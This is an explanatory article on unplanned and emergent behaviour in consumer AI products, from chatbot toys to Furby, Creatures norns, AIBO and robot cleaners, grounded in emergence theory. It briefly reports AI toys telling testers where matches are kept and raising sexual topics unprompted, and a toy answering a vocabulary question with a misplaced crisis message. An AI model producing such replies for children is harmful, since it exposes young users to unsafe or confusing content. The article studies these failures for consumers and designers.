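# Emergent and unplanned behaviour in consumer AI products after release

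## What counts as unplanned behaviour in a product that learns

In 2026 a BBC reporter asked My Baby Bunny, a plush toy sold in the United Kingdom for children as young as three, what the word "sexual" meant. The toy said it was sorry the reporter felt this way, added "I can't help with killing you", and recommended the emergency services.

The conversation had started with how babies come about, and the toy's safety system appears to have treated it as a crisis, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'*. Somebody probably prepared a message like this for a child in danger, but nobody meant it to answer a question about vocabulary. Such behaviour is unplanned, meaning that the makers neither specified nor expected it. The term covers harmless, useful and harmful surprises in products such as talking toys, robot pets, floor cleaners,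 home assistants and chatbots.

Older talking toys had a list of things they could say, and a patient tester could check them all. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, point out that a toy with a chatbot inside can compose a new reply to any question a child might ask, which makes it more lifelike and harder to predict. The market for these toys is already large. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, cites a count of 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone.

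Some unplanned behaviour is also emergent. It arises from the interaction of a product's parts, its users and its surroundings, and none of these contains it on its own. (Researchers on language models use a similar phrase, "emergent ability", for something different: an ability that large models have and smaller ones lack.)

### What emergence means

In the short physics essay *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys one set of fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large things behave. An ammonia molecule, which has four atoms, turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, but a sugar molecule, which has about 40, never does, although it obeys the same quantum mechanics. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, even after they had every law they needed.

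Anderson described the relation between a system and its parts as "intellectually a one-way street", on which synthesis is nearly impossible but analysis is often fruitful. He doubted that much else in his argument would carry over from physics to biology or culture, and consumer AI products are even further from physics. But the one-way street is familiar from investigations of product failures, where engineers can often explain afterwards, part by part, what none of them foresaw.

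Anderson did not define exactly what makes a behaviour hard to predict from a system's parts, but Bedau (1997) supplied a definition in *Weak Emergence*. It applies to a system made of small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and checking whether the property appears. The external conditions are the starting state, any later input from outside and, if the rule involves chance, the chance outcomes.

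Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. The rules contain nothing about movement. Yet one arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, changes shape at each step and after four steps returns to its original shape one square further along the diagonal. On an empty grid, it keeps travelling forever.

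The future of a lone glider in the Game of Life can be worked out with pencil and paper, so on Bedau's strict wording its motion is not weakly emergent. But in general, nobody can tell without running the game whether a random scatter of live cells will produce a glider within the next hundred steps. People learned by running the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, that it spreads irregularly and settles down only after 1,103 steps. No shortcut can work for every pattern, because a large enough pattern can carry out any computation, and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary computation will stop.

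Philosophers have also defended a stronger notion, in which the whole acts on its parts with a causal power that the parts do not supply. Bedau found this "uncomfortably like magic", and it isn't needed to explain anything a toy does. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection to Bedau's own version, that "only by simulation" describes the limits of human knowledge rather than a feature of the world. Bedau had already argued that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. The dispute makes little practical difference to a manufacturer. Bedau also allowed for looser versions, in which a shortcut exists but is too long for any human to follow, and with or without such a shortcut, the manufacturer has to run the product to find out what it does.

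Running the Game of Life from many random starting patterns shows that most of them soon produce gliders, and lets us measure how many do. Testers can measure how often a toy gives a bad answer in the same way, but external conditions make this harder. The Game of Life receives no input after someone sets the first pattern, while a toy takes in new material with every sentence a child speaks, in rooms the maker has never seen.

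### Bugs, misuse and scripts

An ordinary bug occurs when one part of a product departs from its specification, and repairing that part fixes the problem. For example, one toy robot that Murray and colleagues bought could not hold an internet connection long enough to work. Another, Miko 3, sometimes transcribed its own name as "CS GO", the short title of a shooting game for players of 17 and over. When told to dance, it then described the dance moves in the game. The transcription error was an ordinary bug, but the language model processed the resulting text as it was designed to. In a purely emergent case, there is no initial error, and every part can pass its own inspection.

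Misuse is harder to separate from unplanned behaviour because it depends on what the user intends. A person who sets out to make a toy talk about sex, and succeeds, has found a weakness in the toy but planned the talk themselves. Wang Le, chief executive of the Singapore company FoloToy, defended its teddy bear Kumma along these lines in Newsmax's *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026). He told the news agency AFP that the consumer group's testers "used some words children would not use". Murray and colleagues grant that a child would be unlikely to use one of those words. They also report that the bear went on to bring up sexual subjects the testers had not mentioned, and the testers' choice of words cannot fully explain that.

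Children also test AI products. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave 76 children aged seven to nine a program called ToyTalk to design and question an AI version of a favourite toy. About three in five of the children's messages probed what the toy knew, who it was or what it could do. Nineteen of the 68 children whose messages the researchers analysed fed it at least one false statement, and some tested whether it would say bad words. The workshop taught children to check AI answers, so these figures probably overstate how much probing goes on at home. Still, a maker that counts a child's curiosity as misuse will exclude a large share of unplanned behaviour from its definition.

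Some products only appear to learn. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent recordings of a child's speech to a server, which chose the most fitting reply from more than 8,000 lines that writers had prepared. The doll could mention a detail from an earlier conversation weeks later. The writers had planned for this, though a child may well have felt that the doll was getting to know them.

Planned behaviour can also look unplanned. For one lesson, ToyTalk's designers let teachers switch on a mode that added false details to some toys' answers. If the model wrote that a caterpillar ate three apples, for example, the program could change the number to five before the child saw the reply. A pupil could not have told this from a spontaneous mistake. A user's surprise is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is unplanned. Whether it is unplanned depends on what the makers specified and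 expected, which outsiders can seldom see.

### Inside a talking toy

Makers do not always disclose what is in their products. Murray and colleagues found the likely suppliers of one toy's language model only in the fine print, and could not determine which model another toy used. ToyTalk is easier to examine. One child set up a toy shark that worked at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and asked it where the owner, Mr Krabs, was. The shark replied that he was probably in his office, counting his treasure. The spelling in the log suggests that the child typed the question. The same question spoken to a plush toy of similar design would take the following route.

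The toy first picks up sound through a microphone. Some toys record only while the child holds down a button, some wait for a wake word, and at least one listens all the time. Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text, and a toy that works as ToyTalk does uses only that text from then on. If the software gets a word wrong, every later stage uses the wrong word in place of what the child said.

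The toy's software now assembles the material for an answer. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the maker's standing instructions. In ToyTalk, most of this prompt comes from the child's settings for purpose, character, tone and rules. The software then adds the recent conversation, any relevant passages from stored documents, and the new question. Everything must fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can use when producing an answer. Whatever the software leaves out cannot affect the answer. For example, ToyTalk shows the child a photograph of the toy but never passes it to the model, so the shark's colour can affect the toy's replies only if someone has described it in words.

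The assembled text goes to a general-purpose model, which its developer trained for many uses and another company or research group builds into a product. ToyTalk uses Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta with about three billion weights. Weights are the numbers that make up most of a model, and training adjusts them until the model can predict well how a text continues. Most models add some randomness to the choice of words, which Murray and colleagues say is why a toy can give different answers to the same question.

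In the shark example, the restaurant came from the child's settings and Mr Krabs from an earlier reply. The office and the treasure presumably came from patterns in the text Meta used to train the model, which combined all these elements only when the child asked a question. Xiao and colleagues observe that a model may develop features of a character that nobody specified. They expected invention in general, but nobody had planned this particular office, which is a very minor and harmless case of emergent behaviour.

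Some toys then pass the answer through a filter, which blocks or replaces text on unwelcome subjects. A filter can also check the question before it reaches the model. My Baby Bunny's crisis message might have come from a filter or from the model's training, and we can't tell which from the wording alone. Speech software reads the result aloud. The product may then save part of the exchange in persistent memory, which its software feeds back to the model in later sessions. The maker can also replace the instructions, the filter or the whole model over a remote connection.

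### Latent and acquired behaviour

When a toy does something in March that it never did in December, either it could always do it or something in it has changed. Behaviour is latent if the product could already produce it when sold but it appeared only with use. Behaviour is acquired if the product became able to produce it after sale, through learning, memory or an update.

WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* probably describes a case of the latent kind. A producer asked the Alilo Smart Bunny where the matches were and got a stock refusal. On another occasion, a colleague asked a similar question and the toy said matches are usually in a place like a kitchen drawer near the stove. The different wording and the model's randomness are enough to explain the different answers, even if the toy had not changed.

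ToyTalk provides a clear case of acquired behaviour. A child told a toy that its name was Mia, came back the next day and asked for its name, and the toy answered "Mia". A new toy would not have had that information. A product can also lose what it has acquired. The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy departed from what a child expected, and in 36 of them the toy failed to remember something or contradicted its established identity.

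Comparison with a new toy works as a general test, within limits. Testers have to repeat the question many times, since the new toy may give a latent answer only rarely. If the maker has updated the model on its server, the new toy will have changed along with the old one, so testers also need a saved copy of the earlier version.

| What can change after sale | Who or what changes it | Resulting behaviour |
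|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Noise, other speakers, a different home | Latent |
| Conversation | Every new exchange, for as long as its text stays in the context window | Latent |
| Memory | The product's software, which saves and retrieves information | Acquired |
| Instructions and filters | The maker, by remote update; with some settings, the owner | Acquired |
| Model weights | The maker or its model supplier, by further training or by substituting another model | Acquired |

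Products built on language models usually don't belong in the last row, even if the box says "learning", because many of them never update their weights in the home. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that providers update such models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months, rather than after each exchange with a user. *SoftModel* (2026) describes the same two phases for neural models in general, training and then use with fixed weights. Some toys retain even less than fixed weights allow. Outside a special chat mode, Miko 3 could not repeat a favourite colour that a tester had told it a moment earlier.

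Cost is one reason to keep a model's weights fixed after release, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks another reason higher. Test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so they would no longer apply to a model that changed its own weights in each household. Weights may not stay fixed in future products, since both *SoftModel* and *In-Cell Learning* propose ways for a model to keep learning after release.

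A user may not be able to tell whether a model has learned a fact in its weights or is reading it from its context window. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two. In one setup, researchers train a model on 20 facts in succession and then question it without showing it the facts. In the other, they leave the model unchanged and put the relevant fact in the prompt with the question. A toy that greets a child by name is almost certainly reading the name from its context window.

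*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) shows that a product can acquire substantial new behaviour without any change to its model's weights. The paper tested an unchanged model with an external memory on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, running each task four times. After every conversation, the system wrote a short rule to use in later ones. When it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory. When it was also given the correct solution after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. A second model that read the first one's rules also did better than it had alone. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback in their experiment was always accurate, which a family's would not be.

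When a company does change the weights, it often fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The same weights hold everything the model can do, and *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) describes the usual consequence, in which a team improves a model's mathematics and finds that its creative writing has become slightly worse. Training can also use a reward signal, which is a score that the model is trained to increase, whether or not the score captures what the maker wanted.

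A company can also replace the model instead of training it. FoloToy's chief executive told AFP, in an article carried by Newsmax, that the company had moved its Kumma bear to a more advanced OpenAI model after the consumer group's report. Because this kind of switch can be made on a server, it can affect bears already in children's homes, and their answers may change even though nobody there has changed a setting.

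## How robot pets and cleaners come to do things nobody wrote

Even a robot with no server, language model or memory can surprise its owner. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts so simple that a reader can trace every signal in them. One has two light sensors at the front and two motor-driven wheels at the back. Each sensor feeds the motor on its own side, and more light makes that motor turn faster. When a lamp stands ahead and to the right, the right sensor gets more light, the right wheel speeds up and the cart swings left, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the two wires, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up until they collide.

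Braitenberg described two carts that differ only in their wiring, and called one a coward and the other aggressive. He argued that people who see only the movements will imagine a more complicated mechanism than the real one, and that it is easier to invent such a machine than to work out its insides by watching it. Anderson thought roughly the opposite about physics, where analysis often succeeds and synthesis fails. But a physicist doing analysis can study the parts, and Braitenberg's observer can't. The owner of a robot pet usually sees only the outside too, while an engineer who can open its log files is closer to the physicist.

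### Fixed rules in a furnished room

Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built working robots from similar reflexes. In the scheme he published in 1986, the lowest layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors and ran all the time, and a higher layer could override signals in the one below. No central program planned the robot's every move. Engineers call this approach behaviour-based robotics. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba floor cleaner in 2002.

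Simple rules and a robot's surroundings can together produce a route that nobody programmed. Suppose a cleaner, simpler than any Roomba, has two rules: drive straight ahead, and turn 90 degrees right on bumping into something. It is a point with no width, and it starts facing north in an empty room 4 metres wide and 3 metres deep. It reaches the north wall, turns right and runs east along the wall to the corner, where it turns right again. From then on it circles the room along the walls, 14 metres a lap, and never returns to the middle.

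If a bookcase is then placed against the north wall, with its near side 2.5 metres from the west wall, the cleaner runs east along the north wall, bumps into the bookcase and turns south. It crosses to the south wall, turns west, then follows the west and north walls back to the bookcase. Its lap is now 11 metres long, and it never enters the eastern 4.5 square metres of the room, more than a third of the floor. A chair leg in its southward path, one metre from the south wall, shortens the lap to 9 metres.

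A robot cleaner in a room with a bookcase can appear to patrol an invisible border. Its program contains no border, and the route results from the program and the furniture together. The cleaner would have followed the same route on the day it was sold in any room with this furniture, so the behaviour was already latent then. Anyone can work out the route on paper when there is only one bookcase, but it is quicker to switch the cleaner on and watch when the room has twelve chair legs, a rug and a cat.

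Early Roombas escaped such loops by moving partly at random. They spiralled outwards, followed walls for a while and, after a bump, set off at a varying angle. They had no map (iRobot's first mapping model came out in 2015) and covered the floor by crossing it many times. Because of the randomness, nobody could predict which patch of carpet a particular run would miss.

In 2016 a man in Arkansas wrote online that his Roomba had spread dog waste through his house. The dog had relieved itself on a rug during the night, before the robot's scheduled run. iRobot told the *Guardian* that it saw this a lot. The wheels, brushes and bumper had all worked as designed, but the waste was too soft to press the bumper. In 2021 the company introduced a model with a camera and promised that it would steer around solid pet waste.

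### Furby and the appearance of learning

Furby, a furry talking toy from 1998, at first spoke an invented language called Furbish and switched to English as its owner played with it. It had 700 or 800 words in its program from the start. Playing with the toy raised what Dave Hampton, who developed Furbish, called the program's "age", and it used more of its English words as that age rose. Many people thought Furby was learning English from them, but Hampton told MEL Magazine that its speech learning was "a complete illusion". A writer for the magazine had wanted a Furby at 13 because it seemed to learn this way, and shouted swear words from *South Park* at it, but it never repeated them.

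The Furby's electronics were simple. Hackaday's *The NSA’s Furby Artificial Intelligence Scare* (2024) identifies a small controller descended from the 6502, a 1970s processor, and a separate speech chip. But the toy's advertisements had mentioned "learning", and Gizmodo attributes the reaction of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, to that word. Officials there reasoned that a toy that learned English must contain a recorder, so they banned Furbies from the agency's offices in case one repeated something secret.

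*Was Your Furby Spying On You?*, from Ripley's Believe It or Not!, quotes the NSA's memo, which extended the rule on recording devices to toys "with built-in recorders that repeat the audio with synthesized sound". Roger Shiffman, who ran Furby's manufacturer, Tiger Electronics, replied that the toy did not record or mimic voices and that the NSA had not done its homework. Shiffman had a product to defend, but his denial agrees with Hampton's account and with the toy's patent, so the memo's details were wrong. Snopes explains that the patent describes an English vocabulary already in the program, which the toy reveals over time.

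Internal NSA documents from 1999, made public in 2024 after a freedom-of-information request, include discussion from a staff mailing list. Hackaday's reading is that nobody at the agency seems to have wanted to take a Furby apart, and a ban was easier. Steven Aftergood, a critic of government secrecy, told MEL Magazine that the ban was appropriate because people entering a secure area should give up their electronics anyway. Another interviewee defended it by pointing out that somebody could have converted a Furby to record, or hidden a recorder inside one.

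Furby also shows why comparing a used toy with a new one is a weak test for learned behaviour. The used Furby speaks English and the new one doesn't, which suggests learning where there was none. A better test gives two new toys the same amount of play but different lessons. If one English-edition Furby hears Spanish from its owner and another hears Finnish, both will end up speaking the same English. Toys that do learn from their owners should behave differently after different lessons.

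### What a norn learns

The computer game Creatures, released in November 1996, passes this test. Its players raise norns, small two-legged animals that live in a cartoon landscape of food, toys and lifts. The mouse pointer is a hand that players can use to stroke or slap a norn. Steve Grand, the game's designer, later wrote that almost a million enthusiasts kept norns as pets.

*Creatures*, a technical paper by Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) published before the game, describes a norn's brain as having about 1,000 simulated nerve cells and 5,000 connections. Around 128 inputs carry what the norn senses, including its own needs. Each of the 640 cells in a middle region has one to four inputs and fires only when all of them are active at once. One such cell might come to represent "food in view and hungry". The last group has 16 cells, one for each action, such as walking west or activating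 the object in view. The norn performs the action whose cell fires most strongly.

128 inputs can form about 11 million combinations of up to four, but a norn has room for only 640. The connections start out random. Those that bring repeated reward tend to last, while the others wither and reattach elsewhere, so the combinations a norn comes to recognise depend on its experience.

Reward comes from a simulated chemistry. Each need, or "drive", is a chemical with a level that rises and falls, and two reactions connect drives with learning:

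drive reducer + drive → reward

drive raiser → drive + punishment

When a hungry norn eats, the food releases a reducer, which uses up some of the hunger and produces the reward chemical. Reward strengthens the connections that led to the decision to eat. If the norn is full, the reducer has no hunger to react with, so it produces no reward. Norns therefore learn to eat when hungry and not when full, although the same reaction rules apply in both cases.

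Every connection in a norn's brain has a short-term strength and a long-term one. A reward or punishment changes the short-term strength sharply. The two strengths then move towards each other, the long-term one more slowly. Grand and colleagues wanted a norn to avoid immediately repeating a painful action, but not to be put off it for life by one bad experience. Norns also generalise from past experience. Suppose a norn has done badly by approaching things with staring eyes and by hitting big green things. When it first meets a big green thing with staring eyes, both memories discourage it from approaching or hitting it.

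Heredity is a second source of new behaviour. About 320 genes specify a norn's brain regions, chemical reactions and receptors. A young norn gets a mixture of its parents' genes, with a few random mutations and an occasional missing or duplicated gene. A mutation might make a norn more timid by changing how strongly a brain region responds to a chemical, even though there is no gene for fearfulness itself. Players could email norns to one another, and Sharples, who reviewed the game for *Times Higher Education*, expected this exchange to make interesting mutations more likely.

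The makers saw behaviour they had not written. Grand and colleagues reported norns that seemed to cooperate in playing with a ball, and "chase" scenes that looked like unrequited love, but said it was very difficult to tell how much of this was genuine and how much the observers had read into it. Sharples mentions the ball games without that reservation. In Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002), Grand recalled that his mother was watching one of these chases when the program crashed, and that she cried. He said he had programmed the rules for nerve cells, chemicals and genes, and that the creatures' behaviour emerged from the network they formed.

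A chase may need only a simple mechanism. A norn looks at one object at a time and acts on that object. If the object is another norn, and approaching it has brought reward before, the first norn will keep walking towards it. If the second norn then walks away, anyone watching will see a rejected suitor. Braitenberg's light-seeking carts would appear to chase a moving lamp in much the same way.

Toby Simpson, the game's producer, was franker about what the team knew. Jenkins (1998), in *From Creatures to Androids*, quotes him as saying that they "didn't fully understand some of the 'why's'" behind the behaviour that emerged. He also told Tes, in *Gene genies*, that the software had always surprised its makers. Surprise was a selling point for the game, so his remarks deserve some caution, but the doubts expressed in the technical paper make them easier to believe.

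### Habits that start by accident

A connection in a norn's brain stays sensitive to reward for some time after use, because the benefit of an action often arrives a little late. A stroke therefore strengthens whatever connections are still sensitive, including some that the player never meant to encourage. Someone who strokes a norn for leaving a poisonous plant alone may instead be rewarding the three steps it took afterwards.

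A much simpler learner is enough to show where this leads. Suppose a robot dog has five ways of greeting its owner, one of which is a shake of the head, and stores a value V for each. After every greeting, it updates the value of the one it has just used:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 if a stroke follows and 0 if none does. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the value. With α = 0.2, the value moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result. All five values start at 0. The robot picks its greetings at random, but greetings with higher values are more likely. In this example, the probability of a greeting is proportional to e^(V/0.2), which is a standard kind of rule. The other four values stay at 0 in the table.

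| Event | Value of the head-shake | Chance that the next greeting is a head-shake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20% |
| Head-shake, then a stroke | 0.20 | 40% |
| Head-shake, then a stroke | 0.36 | 60% |
| Head-shake, no stroke | 0.29 | 51% |

The owner may have stroked the robot dog both times only because she had just come home. Even so, these two coincidences have tripled the chance that the dog will shake its head. Because it now does this more often, more of her strokes will follow a head-shake.

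If she keeps stroking the dog after one greeting in four, whatever the greeting, then every value tends towards 0.25 as the robot keeps trying things, and the head-shake loses its advantage. With α = 0.2, however, each value keeps varying, typically by about 0.14 in either direction, and a greeting whose value is 0.14 higher than another's is twice as likely to be chosen. A dog like this would have favourite greetings that changed for no reason its owner could find.

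But perhaps the head-shake amuses her, and she begins to stroke the dog after four out of five head-shakes. The value then climbs to about 0.8. If the other greetings have values of 0.25, the robot will shake its head about four times in five. Her stroking now sustains a habit that started by accident. This is a feedback loop, in which a product's behaviour changes how the user goes on to shape it. This loop involves one dog and one household, but some companies train a single model on the reactions of many users.

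The American psychologist B. F. Skinner reported a similar effect in his 1948 paper *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a feeder offered food at regular intervals, regardless of what the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner's explanation was that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food came, so the next food was more likely to arrive during the same movement.

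Other psychologists doubted this. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag published a study in which they repeated the experiment and observed the birds more closely. As feeding time approached, the birds mostly came to peck, even though they had been making other movements when the early deliveries of food arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that chance pairings could not explain the result and that much of the behaviour comes from what hungry pigeons already tend to do.

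This kind of argument is easier to settle for a robot, because an engineer can read the update rule and log the strokes it receives. But Staddon and Simmelhag's point still partly applies. The robot dog can form an odd habit only from actions already programmed into it. Its designers wrote the head-shake but did not plan for the dog to rely on it as a greeting.

### The norns that forgot how to eat

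In Creatures 2, released in 1998, many norns began walking into walls after about an hour of play and seemed to forget how to eat and sleep. Players named the condition One Hour Stupidity Syndrome. The fan-written Creatures Wiki page of that name gives a player called Lis Morris's explanation that the norns' own actions generated too much of the reward and punishment chemicals, which built up in the brain. The brain then received reward all the time, whether or not the norn had done anything useful.

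The robot dog's formula shows why this is damaging. If r is 1 after every greeting, each greeting's value climbs towards 1 and reaches 0.99 after 20 tries. Once all five greetings have the same value, the dog picks each 20 per cent of the time, as it did when it was new. More praise can't help, because praise no longer distinguishes one greeting from another.

Two other players offered different explanations from Morris's. Chris Double found that a norn could not ignore a bouncing ball or the player's hand long enough to go and eat a piece of cheese. LummoxJR thought the region for recognising combinations was too small for the number of inputs. Players released several different sets of repaired genes, and according to Creatures Wiki all of them solved the problem. If so, the cause was probably a poor balance among several parts, since a single broken part would not have so many independent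 fixes.

*Peeking inside the mind of a norn* (2025), a player's blog post, describes Socrates, a norn whose genes left her unable to learn, so she relied on instinct and her player's guidance. She helped players discover that learning was broken in ordinary Creatures 2 norns, presumably because they managed no better than she did. The developer, CyberLife, released an official update that September. According to the Creatures Wiki, it didn't satisfy everyone, and many breeders turned to versions made by players.

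*Peeking inside the mind of a norn* describes a different problem in Creatures 3, whose genes let new experience overwrite old. A norn could become confused about food after meeting a machine that gave it both fatty snacks and pain. This corresponds to α close to 1 in the formula, which makes an action's value little more than its latest result. Players produced genes that added new experience to what the norn already knew, which is the effect of a smaller α. Every maker of a learning pet has to choose this learning rate. A high rate lets an owner teach a trick in an afternoon, but a couple of badly timed strokes can teach a bad habit just as fast. A low rate protects against such accidents, but many owners will conclude that the pet doesn't learn at all.

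Makers can also limit how experience changes a pet by giving it instincts. In the Creatures games, a norn acquires its instincts through the same system it uses to learn. While it sleeps, the program presents it with a new situation and its consequence every five seconds, and each pair strengthens a connection in its brain as real experience would. Norns that players bred without instincts were interesting to raise but very inefficient without help, particularly around lifts.

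### AIBO and its successor

In 1999 Sony released AIBO, a robot dog for the home that learned from praise. Masahiro Fujita, one of its engineers, described the method in a 2001 paper, *AIBO: Toward the Era of Digital Creatures*. A stimulus such as an outstretched hand could lead to any of several responses, each with its own probability. A pat on the head raised the probability of the response the dog had just given. The head-shake example works in much the same way, and an AIBO could have had the same accidents.

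AIBO also had a process that Sony called growth, in which its software replaced a puppy's set of behaviours with an adult's. This resembles Furby's schedule, although an owner's treatment of an AIBO could influence the result. When an AIBO did something new, its owner could not easily tell whether praise or growth was the cause.

The publicly known surprises for Sony involved AIBO's customers more than the robot dogs themselves. The first 3,000 for Japan, at 250,000 yen each, sold out in about 20 minutes. After Sony stopped repairing the dogs in 2014, owners took broken ones to a Buddhist temple for funerals. An odd habit in a single AIBO would have been much less likely to be recorded, because its owner could not see the probabilities inside it and had no second dog, raised differently, to compare it with.

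In January 2018 Sony began selling a successor, spelled aibo, with cameras and a connection to the company's servers. According to Sony, the new dog learns which actions please its owner, and its development also draws on data from other aibos. Sony's announcements did not specify how praise changes the dog's behaviour. Because the dog is connected, a new trick may come from a software update or from other aibos' data, as well as from its owner's petting.

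### Claims that a pet develops a personality

Casio makes a stronger claim for Moflin, a palm-sized furry robot without legs or speech that it released in Japan in November 2024. The company says Moflin grows attached to its owner over about 50 days and can develop any of more than four million personalities. Its app describes the pet's character in terms such as energetic, cheerful, shy and affectionate. Ropet's makers, who showed the furry desktop robot at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in 2025, also promise a character that develops through contact with its owner.

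A total of four million is easy to reach, since four scales with 45 steps each make 4.1 million combinations. Casio has not said that it counts this way. If it does, most neighbouring combinations would look identical to an owner. The total also doesn't show whether a pet's place on the scales comes from learning, a schedule or chance at the factory.

The best evidence on such claims comes from other robots. In *Promises, Promises*, Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) collected 174 statements from the packaging, manuals and web pages of four social robots: Eilik, Miko 3, Moxie and Vector. They could test 64 of them in a laboratory, and 63 held up. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers deliberately marked generously and spent at most a few minutes looking for evidence of each claim. They also had to exclude sweeping marketing statements, as well as every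 claim about Vector, whose test unit never worked. A promise that a pet will become unique over several weeks would be very hard to check by this method.

Eilik, the cheapest of the four, has what its maker calls an "Emotion Engine". Gunawan and colleagues found that it worked as described, and that a diagram in the manual showed all the responses they could expect. The engine is a list of stimuli and reactions. For example, a knock on the head triggers a vibration sensor and makes Eilik act dazed.

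Claims about learning can also overstate what a toy does. A brand manager told Jolin, for the 2017 *Guardian* article *‘He’s our child’*, that the toy robot Meccano MAX modifies its behaviour as it learns about its owner and "tailors itself to become a better friend". The only mechanism she described was that MAX stores the owner's answers to its questions. This lets the toy remember a favourite colour, for example, but that is far less than most parents would take her claim to mean.

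The company behind Cozmo, a small wheeled robot with an expressive screen for a face, was more open about the rules. Company co-founder Hanns Tappeiner told Jolin that a low battery makes Cozmo need its charger and that losing several games in a row makes it angrier and angrier. Continued rough treatment will probably make it refuse to play. But Tappeiner said no owner would ever end up with a sad Cozmo that always stayed in a corner. His team had evidently decided in advance how far bad treatment could shape the robot.

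People still see personalities in these robots. The reviewer in TechRadar's *What will tomorrow’s children make of robot pets?* wrote that his Cozmo was bored and that he felt terrible for ignoring it, although he knew it was only circuitry and sensors. Fangwu Tung, who had studied the responses of 578 children to robot toys, told TechRadar that people somehow project personality onto interactive toys. Owners' reports are therefore weak evidence that a pet has developed a personality, since owners may well report one in a robot that has not changed.

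The test that exposes Furby could settle much of this for Moflin and Ropet. A dozen new pets would get the same hours of attention for two months, but half would be handled gently and the other half would be exposed to loud noise and rough handling. Observers who didn't know which pets had received which treatment would then sort them by behaviour alone. If the observers did no better than chance, the apparent personality would come from a fixed schedule, random variation or the owner's imagination. If they succeeded, the treatment would have shaped the pets' behaviour.

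A Moflin that became shy would still be behaving as Casio's designers expected, because they included shyness among its traits and presumably decided what should increase it. An unplanned habit would be one that no trait in the app describes, such as squeaking whenever somebody opens the fridge.

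## What a general-purpose language model brings into a product

Mattel's Hello Barbie could say only the lines its writers had given it, much as the robot dog could form habits only from the movements its designers had given it. A toy built on a general-purpose language model has no fixed script. Its maker starts with a model that can already do many things, most of them unrelated to toys, and then tries to restrict what it does.

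### A doll with 8,000 lines

Mattel developed Hello Barbie with ToyTalk, a San Francisco company that happens to share its name with Xiao and colleagues' later program for children. *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) describes how, for a question the doll might ask, the company's writers listed dozens of words that the speech recognition software should detect in the child's answer. If the doll asked how the child was and the software detected "good" or "fine", the doll replied "Great! Me, too." If it detected a negative word, the doll replied with sympathy. The writers prepared the doll for nearly 200 answers to a question about music. When the software detected no usable word, the doll gave an all-purpose reply such as "Really? No way!" A conversation could run to 200 exchanges, but everything the doll said was recorded in advance.

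Mattel's staff could therefore argue about individual words. They rejected "cockroach" because a prankster could cut the recording down to a swear word. One employee objected to praising a keen reader as "a lover of the literary", and a lawyer worried that a prize for clearing up bugs would encourage children to squash them. The company had learned to be careful in 1992, when an earlier doll said "Math class is tough" and Mattel had to apologise and delete the line.

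Outsiders could also check the doll's dialogue. On the day the doll went on sale, Reese (2015), in *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids*, pointed readers to more than 260 pages of it. The dialogue could change after sale, but somebody could still read each new line before a child heard it. KUNC's *Hello, Barbie! What Do You Want To Talk About Today?* (2015) mentions that Mattel would update the replies, and according to Mattel's *Hello Barbie Instruction Manual* (2015), the doll downloaded updates automatically while in its charging stand.

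Someone can read every line in advance and still not know how a line will sound in conversation. Vlahos watched a test in August 2015 in which the doll asked a seven-year-old about the last nice thing her sister had done. The girl answered that her sister had helped with a project and then destroyed it. The doll said, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" and soon afterwards asked whether she had told her sister lately how cool she was. Another girl became frightened and left the table when the doll mentioned seeing orange fur, which was a clue in a pretend zoo mystery. She had looked for the fur in the room.

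Those lines would have looked mostly harmless on the page. The trouble came from the combination of the line and the child, so even a scripted doll can show emergent behaviour. But the script set a firm limit on how bad that behaviour could get. Hello Barbie could be tactless about a sister, but it could explain how to light a match only if a writer had written the explanation and an actress had recorded it.

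### Replies that nobody has read

A language model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without a list of finished replies to choose from. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The toy's software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities from the longer text.

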